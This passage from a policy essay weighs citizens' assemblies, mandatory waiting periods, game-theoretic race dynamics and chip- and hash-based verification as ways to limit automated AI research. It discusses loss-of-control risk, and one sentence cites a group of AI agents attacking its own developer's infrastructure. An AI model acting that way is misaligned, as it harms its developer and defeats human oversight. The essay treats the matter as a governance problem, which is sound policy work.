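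L2 looks like the best fit, because an assembly would have real influence and elected politicians could still overrule it. But its effect depends heavily on whether the legislature can act. If Congress were deadlocked, a rule that took effect by default would stay in force, and the assembly would in practice have legislated. If the rule needed Congress's approval instead, the same deadlock would block it. One compromise would be a default rule that expires after a year unless Congress renews it. The framework allows for limits like this, such as a decision that binds for two years or until a model passes a particular test.

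### A citizens' council for AI constitutions

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) offers a more detailed proposal, a People's AI Constitution Council that would give citizens power through government purchasing. A hundred randomly selected Americans would be briefed for three months, then serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions, which are documents that set out the values and rules a developer trains its model to follow. Companies that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three.

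The members would choose among constitutions submitted by developers, research organizations and any member of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would test how models behaved under each one and could call the council back if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate. Each new council could keep, amend or replace the previous council's choices.

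For federal purchasing, the council would be close to L4 on the Democracy Levels scale, since its choices would be binding and new councils would follow on a fixed schedule. Elsewhere it would have no formal power. Companies could ignore it and give up federal contracts, though Frazier expects few to do so and thinks large private customers would come to prefer the same standard. CAISI would also have considerable influence, because it would help prepare the briefing and assess the candidates.

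This design avoids some of Lafont's objection, since Congress would have to create the council and nobody would be legally required to follow it. Three months of briefing is far more than any assembly gets. But the council would be a poor way to limit automated AI research. A constitution can tell a model to ask before taking drastic action, but it doesn't determine how long a company must wait before using that model to build the next one. A purchasing rule also covers only what a company sells to the government, whereas automated research happens inside the company. The contracts would have to include conditions on internal use, and a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere might refuse them.

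### A national answer to a worldwide risk

Democratic theorists disagree about who is entitled to a say. Some include everyone who has to obey the rule, which for an American law on AI research would mostly mean people and companies in the United States. Others include everyone the decision affects. An American assembly would leave out about 96% of the world's population, whom a loss of control over AI could also kill.

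A national assembly decides for foreigners whichever way it votes. If it permits automating AI research, it accepts a risk of extinction on behalf of people in Kenya or Brazil, and it is hard to see what would entitle 100 Americans to do that. A restriction seems much easier to justify, since a country may surely restrict its own companies without asking the rest of the world, but it would also make a patient in Nairobi wait longer for a cure.

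In 2021, the Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis tried to include everyone. Its organizers used a lottery weighted by population to pick places around the world. Local organizations recruited people there, and a second lottery narrowed them to 100 members. The members met online around the time of COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow, and issued a declaration that no government had promised to act on.

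With 100 seats, each member would represent about 82 million people. India and China would each have 17 or 18 seats and the United States about four, while most countries would have none. That is fair to individuals, but a government could easily dismiss the result if none of its citizens took part.

Language caused much of the trouble. Speakers had to pause for interpreters, who often had no time to convey nuance, stories or context. The assembly's evaluators found that the quality of translation varied between members and that organizers couldn't translate some of the learning materials. English was the common language, so English speakers had easier access to information. The evaluators recommended exploring live digital translation. AI could provide it cheaply, but it has tended to work worst in languages with little digital text, so the members who most needed translation might benefit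 least.

The evaluators also thought the assembly's framing might have favored richer people by focusing on cutting emissions rather than adapting to a hotter climate. An assembly on AI could have the same problem. Organizers from rich countries would probably ask how to prevent a loss of control. Members from poor countries might be at least as concerned about whether they would get the medicines and income AI could bring, and who would own the systems that produced them.

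A global assembly on AI could repeat the 2021 design with more seats and much better translation. Another option is to hold national assemblies on the same question with the same briefing, and compare the results. The Danish Board of Technology coordinated an exercise like this in 2009, when about 4,000 people in 38 countries discussed climate policy on a single day. National assemblies need little translation between members, and each has a government to report to, but members never hear directly from the people in other countries whom their choices would affect. A third option is the single UN assembly that Landemore proposes.

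Under any of these designs, it would be hard to include people who can't speak freely. A Chinese member who publicly disagreed with Beijing about AI could face consequences at home, and organizers could not protect them. Confidential votes would help, but such members still could not speak freely in the discussion.

A global assembly would also have no world legislature to adopt its text by default, so it would be limited to L1 unless governments agreed by treaty to do more. Developers could commit sooner, for instance by promising not to shorten a waiting period that the assembly had endorsed. But a company can usually withdraw a voluntary promise, so the assembly would depend on the businesses it was supposed to restrain.

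Until governments agree to something stronger, a national assembly could reserve part of its program for people from other countries, either as witnesses or as a second panel that votes separately. Lafont argues that a mini-public doesn't have to mirror the nation to make better decisions, and mentions adding foreigners as one change that might improve them. When a risk crosses every border, there is also a democratic case for including them. If the domestic members accepted a risk that the foreign panel rejected, legislators who sided with their own citizens would at least have to explain why.

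## Could a limit arrive in time and hold against rivals?

France's climate convention met over about nine months, and parliament passed the resulting law about 13 months after the last session. A limit on automated AI research might be needed much sooner. It would also have to hold even if competing developers and countries hadn't accepted it.

### How far AI could move in nine months

Kinniment and colleagues found in November that the time horizon of AI agents was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend continues, the growth over any period is:

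growth = 2 multiplied by itself (months ÷ 3.6) times

In nine months, the horizon would double 2.5 times, growing to about 5.7 times its current length. During a 90-day wait, it would grow to about 1.8 times its current length. The best public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours in METR's newer, harder set. By the end of a nine-month assembly, they would be able to complete tasks of up to about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks.

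Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. Even if it does, a horizon 5.7 times longer would not make research 5.7 times faster or AI 5.7 times more dangerous. The horizon measures tasks with checkable answers, and models are weaker at other tasks. Newsroom America reported that, in the same round of tests, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The figure for the 90-day wait also assumes that developers keep improving their models at the usual speed, which the wait should prevent.

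Some limits would also stay relevant longer than others. A ban on using any model with a horizon above 40 hours could be out of date before the members finished writing it, but a rule that requires a delay whenever a model is much stronger than the last one that was delayed would still make sense nine months later. For a rule like that, the main problem with a slow assembly is what developers do while it deliberates.

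How serious that problem is depends on whose forecast is right. Jurkovic argues in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026) that avoiding a catastrophe could well require aggressive pacing or a pause within six to 12 months. An assembly that started now would leave a legislature at most three months to act. If Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation is closer to the truth, there is time for several assemblies.

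### Deciding in advance

The quickest way to respond is to agree on the rule before anyone needs it. Xiyue wants assemblies to do this for emergencies. One legal tool that could make this work is a default rule that takes effect automatically if the responsible agency misses its deadline. Congress wrote such rules when it regulated hazardous waste, and Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, wants the same for AI.

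An assembly could recommend, for example, that a 90-day wait start automatically once outside evaluators find that AI has doubled the pace of a developer's research. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to slow down with little setup time. If that is right, the slow part is reaching political agreement, which an assembly could help do beforehand.

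The trigger has to allow for the time measurement takes. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and at the current rate the time horizon would grow about 1.6 times in that period. If confirming that a model had reached the trigger took as long, members who wanted a wait to begin before models could do 100-hour tasks would need to set the trigger at about 61 hours.

Evaluators might also be unable to tell whether a developer has met the condition, since METR finds these capabilities increasingly hard to measure. Members could decide that the wait starts anyway when evaluators can't tell. That would give developers a good reason to help the evaluators, although a vague test might hold up harmless models.

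A bigger weakness of advance rules is that members can only write them for emergencies they can imagine. Few people in 2025 would have written a rule for a group of agents attacking its own developer's infrastructure. Some discretion is therefore unavoidable, but members can decide who has it and how soon someone must review its use.

### A panel on call

A standing panel could respond to unexpected events. Members of Frazier's proposed AI constitution council would serve for two years. A similar panel on automated research could meet within days of an incident, because its members would already know what a training run is and how evaluators test one.

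But the panel members' knowledge would go out of date, so they would need regular updates. If the trend held, the time horizon would double 6.7 times during a two-year term, growing about a hundredfold. Replacing a quarter of the members every six months would bring in people with a recent briefing while keeping some who remembered earlier decisions.

A two-year term also gives lobbyists time to get to know the members, and members time to become insiders. As members learned more, they would become less like the public. That happens in every assembly, but two years allows much more of it than five weekends. Ostbelgien's citizens' council has shown that a region can keep a body like this running, though its subjects, such as elder care, don't require an answer in a week.

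### Deliberating online

Taiwan has used a faster format. In 2024 the government wanted public advice on fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI-generated fakes of real people. Tang, then digital minister, recalls that the government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers asking what to do. It then chose 447 people to resemble the population, and they deliberated online in groups of ten, with AI acting only as a facilitator. Members had to convince the nine others in their group before an idea could advance.

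The legislature passed an anti-fraud law a few months later, though scams are so unpopular that it might have done so anyway. Many people would defend faster medical research, so a limit on automated research would need longer discussions, with the people in each group weighing real losses on both sides.

This table compares the delays. The times for the last three routes are guesses about what a well-prepared government could manage.

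| Route | Time to an answer | Growth in time horizon meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Full citizens' assembly | Nine months | 5.7 times |
| Panel like South Korea's on reactors | Three months | 1.8 times |
| Online weekend, including recruitment | Six weeks | 1.3 times |
| Standing panel that already knows the subject | Two weeks | 1.1 times |
| Rule agreed in advance | A few days after the trigger | Almost none |

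The fastest ways to set a limit depend on slow work done in advance. A government could hold one full assembly to write the conditional rule, then keep some assembly members on call to review how officials apply the rule.

### Landemore's three tiers

In August, Landemore proposed starting with something quick and improving it as time allowed. The result would be a global constitution for AI that set out what people want the technology to do and what it should never do.

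In the first tier, AI companies would consult the public through their own chatbots and produce a draft within months. They would publish regional results so that averaging would not hide differences between, say, Western and African priorities. In the second tier, AI facilitators would help people discuss the draft with one another online in real time. In the third, countries and regions would hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly would then ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

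If AI advanced very fast, the world would at least have the first draft. The companies can also reach many people, since ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users and Gemini has more than 900 million. But even if nobody used more than one of them, these users would make up only about 35% of the world's population. Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy and that it would be hard to trace how a model turned people's answers into a text. She replies that early democratic constitutions also excluded most people and that later generations corrected them.

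That reply works better for a statement of principles than for a limit on research. A country can amend a constitution after a century of injustice, but it may be impossible to correct a decision that leads to losing control of AI. The first tier also wouldn't involve much deliberation, because people would be answering a chatbot without hearing from opposing witnesses. Its questions about what AI is for and who should govern it are good ones, but a developer couldn't use the answers to decide how long to wait before using a new model.

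### The Habermas Machine

Landemore's plan relies on AI to turn many people's opinions into one text. The best-known test of this used the Habermas Machine, a system that researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in small groups each wrote their opinion on a political question. The system drafted statements that the whole group might accept. Members ranked the statements and criticized the winning one, and the system revised it.

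More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. They rated the machine's statements clearer and less biased than those of human mediators, and preferred them about 56% of the time. Participants' views also tended to move closer together. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample produced similar results.

A 56% preference is a modest win, but an impressive one for a machine that can work with hundreds of groups at once. It shows that people liked the statements, not that the statements were wise. Members also wrote to the machine instead of arguing with one another, so, unlike the Taiwanese members, they never had to persuade nine skeptical strangers.

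*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) mentions a later method that produces several statements, in proportion to how many people hold each view, which should make AI summaries less likely to lose minority opinions. It also mentions that the city government of Washington, D.C., began using a platform called Deliberation.io for public discussion in 2025.

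AI mediation is more useful for including more people in an assembly than for finishing sooner. In a 60-hour program with 14 hours for choosing limits, a mediator that halved those 14 hours would shorten the program by only about 12%. Most of the nine months goes to recruiting members, briefing them and waiting for the next weekend session.

### Agents that deliberate for people

Anthis and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, had AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. An agent interviews a person about a policy, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other people's agents. A separate AI system drafts the policy and revises it as the agents talk.

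The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions on behalf of simulated people about how to govern large groups of AI agents. The simulated people were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. Human assemblies have the same trouble with vague recommendations, so the researchers switched to a task with unavoidable conflict, in which the agents representing these people had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities.

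In 5,947 of these budget discussions, Anthis and colleagues randomly varied the agents' instructions. An agent got a better result for the person it represented if it wrote longer messages, cooperated less or asked for specific numbers. Speaking later also helped. Arguing from logic rather than personal stories made no significant difference. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those built on four other companies' models. An assembly of agents could therefore favor whoever gave the pushiest instructions or chose the strongest model.

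In the main experiment, 746 Americans each tried three methods and rated their satisfaction out of ten. On average, they gave 7.6 to joining a discussion themselves, 6.9 to sending an AI agent, and 6.1 to giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. They thought joining and sending an agent were about equally fair. But in the discussions people joined, the other four members were AI agents, so the experiment can't show how sending an agent compares with a discussion among people. When asked to imagine choosing between those two, participants split evenly. Four in five were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

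Such agents could be useful for decisions about automated research because they could deliberate in minutes, and because a company might let them examine evidence that it would not show the public. The researchers suggest giving agents this access but did not test it. But a person whose agent changed sides after reading secret evidence could not find out why, which is close to what Lafont calls blind deference.

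The person would also have learned less, since people changed their own budgets somewhat more after taking part directly than after sending an agent. In an essay for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticize AI simulations that stand in for real participation. Anthis and colleagues also want agents to amplify what people say rather than replace them. A sensible trial would let members' agents comment on a draft between an assembly's weekends, then have the members check whether the comments matched their own views.

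### How much time a wait would buy

Developers could slow down if deliberation can't be made much faster. Amodei argues that this would give society more time for public deliberation, among other things. But an assembly may need that time before anyone has agreed to slow down. South Korea solved the same problem by suspending work on its reactors, and a legislature could likewise make developers wait until the assembly reports.

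A temporary wait might not give a public assembly enough time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate that a 60-day wait between AI models would delay superintelligence by about four months. That is less than half the length of a nine-month assembly. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

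Delaying a single training run slows progress even less. In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks while continuing other research. Lifland estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland's model probably underestimates the delay slightly. Researchers can use the six weeks to find better methods, which presumably improve the eventual run.

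These estimates all come from versions of one forecasting model, so they don't confirm one another. But even if the exact numbers are wrong, developers would have to restrict research itself for much longer than the year or two they would gain, and few would do that while their rivals continued.

### Is the race a stag hunt?

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Landemore and Tang argued that this pressure comes mostly from a lack of trust. They compare the race to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay in position. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the others then go hungry. Every hunter would rather share the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will go after a hare.

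Landemore and Tang see two stag hunts, one between developers and one between the United States and China. In each, the players can cooperate to gain enough time to make AI safe (the stag) or settle for a temporary lead (the hare). American companies use the rivalry with China as an excuse not to cooperate with each other, since their main argument against binding rules is "if we slow down, China wins."

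Some invented numbers show how trust matters. Each cell gives the value to you of one combination of choices:

| | Your rival paces | Your rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You pace** | 4 | 0 |
| **You race** | 3 | 3 |

If you think your rival will pace with probability *p*, pacing is worth 4*p* on average, while racing is worth 3 whatever your rival does. Pacing is the better choice only if 4*p* is more than 3, so you must be over 75% sure that your rival will pace. If you are each 70% sure that the other will pace, you both race, although you would both have preferred that you both pace.

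More rivals make this harder. If the plan works only when four others all keep pace, and they decide independently, each must be about 93% likely to keep pace for there to be a 75% chance that all four do.

Landemore and Tang think the solution is assurance, which requires verification and a witness that every side believes. Evaluators who are invited by the developers and apply the developers' own thresholds cannot reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of both AI companies and national governments, to serve as that witness.

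An assembly like that would have the advantage of having no lead in AI to protect. But its members could not assess a data center themselves, so they would be repeating what inspectors told them. If you were 60% sure that your rival was pacing its AI research, hearing the same evidence from 100 citizens should raise your confidence above 75% only if you had suspected the inspectors of lying. Beijing might also distrust an assembly organized by Western academics, and Washington might distrust Chinese members who could not speak freely. No known mini-public has served as a witness between rival powers.

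### When trust is not enough

The stag hunt assumes that racing ahead of a cautious rival is worth only 3. Change that figure to 5 and leave the others alone:

| | Your rival paces | Your rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You pace** | 4 | 0 |
| **You race** | 5 | 3 |

You now do better by racing whatever your rival does. You get 5 instead of 4 if they pace, and 3 instead of 0 if they race. Even if you were certain your rival would pace, you would have no reason to pace too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and no witness can solve it by building trust.

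Whether people see a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose a clear lead would be worth 6 if all went well and nothing if it ended in disaster. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in two would value the lead at 3 and see a stag hunt. Someone who puts it at one in six would value the lead at 5 and see a prisoner's dilemma. The switch comes at one in three. Landemore and Tang may be right about leaders who fear losing control, but a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated would still want to race. Better evidence about the risk could change its choice, but reassurance that rivals would hold back could not.

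Penalties can also change the game. If racing brings an average penalty of 1.5 points, its payoff falls from 5 to 3.5 when the rival paces and from 3 to 1.5 when the rival races. Pacing is then the better choice for anyone who is over 75% sure that the rival will pace, as in the stag hunt. The average penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the punishment, so with a 50% chance of detection the punishment would have to be 3 points. Heavier penalties can make up for poor verification, but only if someone can impose them. Karpf makes a similar point about Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who have an effect only because the government can punish a bank.

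### Checking a company

A waiting rule inside one country is, in principle, fairly easy to check. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that developers send an auditor a "hash" of each version of a model. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from all the model's adjustable numbers. It changes if any of those numbers change, but nobody can reconstruct the model from it. For a set number of days after filing a version's hash, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The legislature might start at ten days and raise the wait to 90.

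annawang would compare each version with the last model that completed a waiting period, so that developers couldn't avoid the wait by making a series of small improvements. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version for one purpose, and the legislature or standards body would then confirm or revoke that decision.

A hash proves that a version existed by a certain date. It can't reveal a model that the developer never filed, so the auditor would also need to see what was running on the company's machines. Even when an auditor has access, rivals may not see all the evidence. After Anthropic's redactions, a rival developer reading METR's assessment would have to take much of it on trust. A law could require the auditor to give regulators the full evidence while keeping it from competitors.

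### Checking a country

Verification between countries is much harder. Most proposals count the specialized chips that frontier AI requires, because large data centers are difficult to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides the job into keeping known chips under control, preventing countries from acquiring more, and finding hidden ones. It argues that finding hidden chips will become unworkable first as the computing power needed for a violation falls.

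Better methods would make that happen sooner, because they let a developer do more with fewer chips. Scher (2026) therefore argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt would have to restrict research as well as hardware. Research is harder to inspect than chips, because an idea for a better training method can fit in a notebook. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, including whistleblowers, search warrants, reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence gathering. Some are not ready for use, and some may prove undesirable.

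An agreement could also become less secure over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between the United States and China in which either side might secretly break out. Available computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheat could catch up with the frozen frontier in less and less time. Suppose a secret project would need 12 months today, and the computing power available to it doubles every year. After two years, the same project might need only three months, so inspectors who took four months to find it would no longer catch it in time.

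Gan finds that cooperation can last as long as each country's gain from the agreement at least covers the cost of enough monitoring to deter cheating. In the calibrated model, verified safety research by both sides extends the agreement to about month 25, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about month 32. The exact months depend on the assumptions, but any treaty on pacing should probably set a date for renewal or tightening.

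Gan expects a leading country that paused to stay ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests, because followers advance partly by copying the leader and have less to copy as they get closer. That would help with a short pause, but not with one lasting the many years Lifland thinks are needed, which is far longer than the American lead over China.

### What an assembly could add to a treaty or a law

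Governments have barely begun to negotiate a limit. Amodei welcomes a hotline that the White House and China set up in September for reporting AI incidents, but agreeing to report incidents is a much smaller step than agreeing on how fast to develop AI. According to Kornbluh, President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

Citizens could not change that position directly, but they could make it easier for a later government to negotiate. An assembly that had heard from the military, patients and developers could say what the country should offer, such as a longer wait if China accepted inspections. Legislators who feared looking weak could cite its report when they voted on a treaty. The Citizens' Track on AI wants to build this kind of deliberation into international talks and sent the UN recommendations for its next global dialogue in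 July.

Members could also decide how much intrusion to accept in their own country. Effective verification might mean reading researchers' code, searching their offices and rewarding colleagues who report them. Experts can estimate how many violations each method would catch, but an assembly is well suited to judge whether catching a few more is worth the loss of liberty from watching thousands of innocent people. Members could reasonably accept inspections of data centers, for instance, but refuse routine monitoring of private messages.

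An assembly could recommend a limit but would have no legal power to enforce it by searching buildings, fining companies or seizing their chips. Competition law also restricts what rival companies may agree among themselves, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Only a legislature could grant an exemption, even if an assembly endorsed one.

Landemore expects that countries which rejected a global AI constitution could lose access to joint safety research and to favorable supplies of chips. Governments would have to impose those penalties, and the one on chips would have limited effect on China because the United States already restricts exports to it. Amodei wants to keep those restrictions during negotiations. Promising to relax them might persuade China to accept inspectors, but relaxing them would leave China with more computing power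 if the agreement collapsed. An American assembly could say whether it would accept that risk, though it would need intelligence officials to estimate how quickly anyone would notice a breach.
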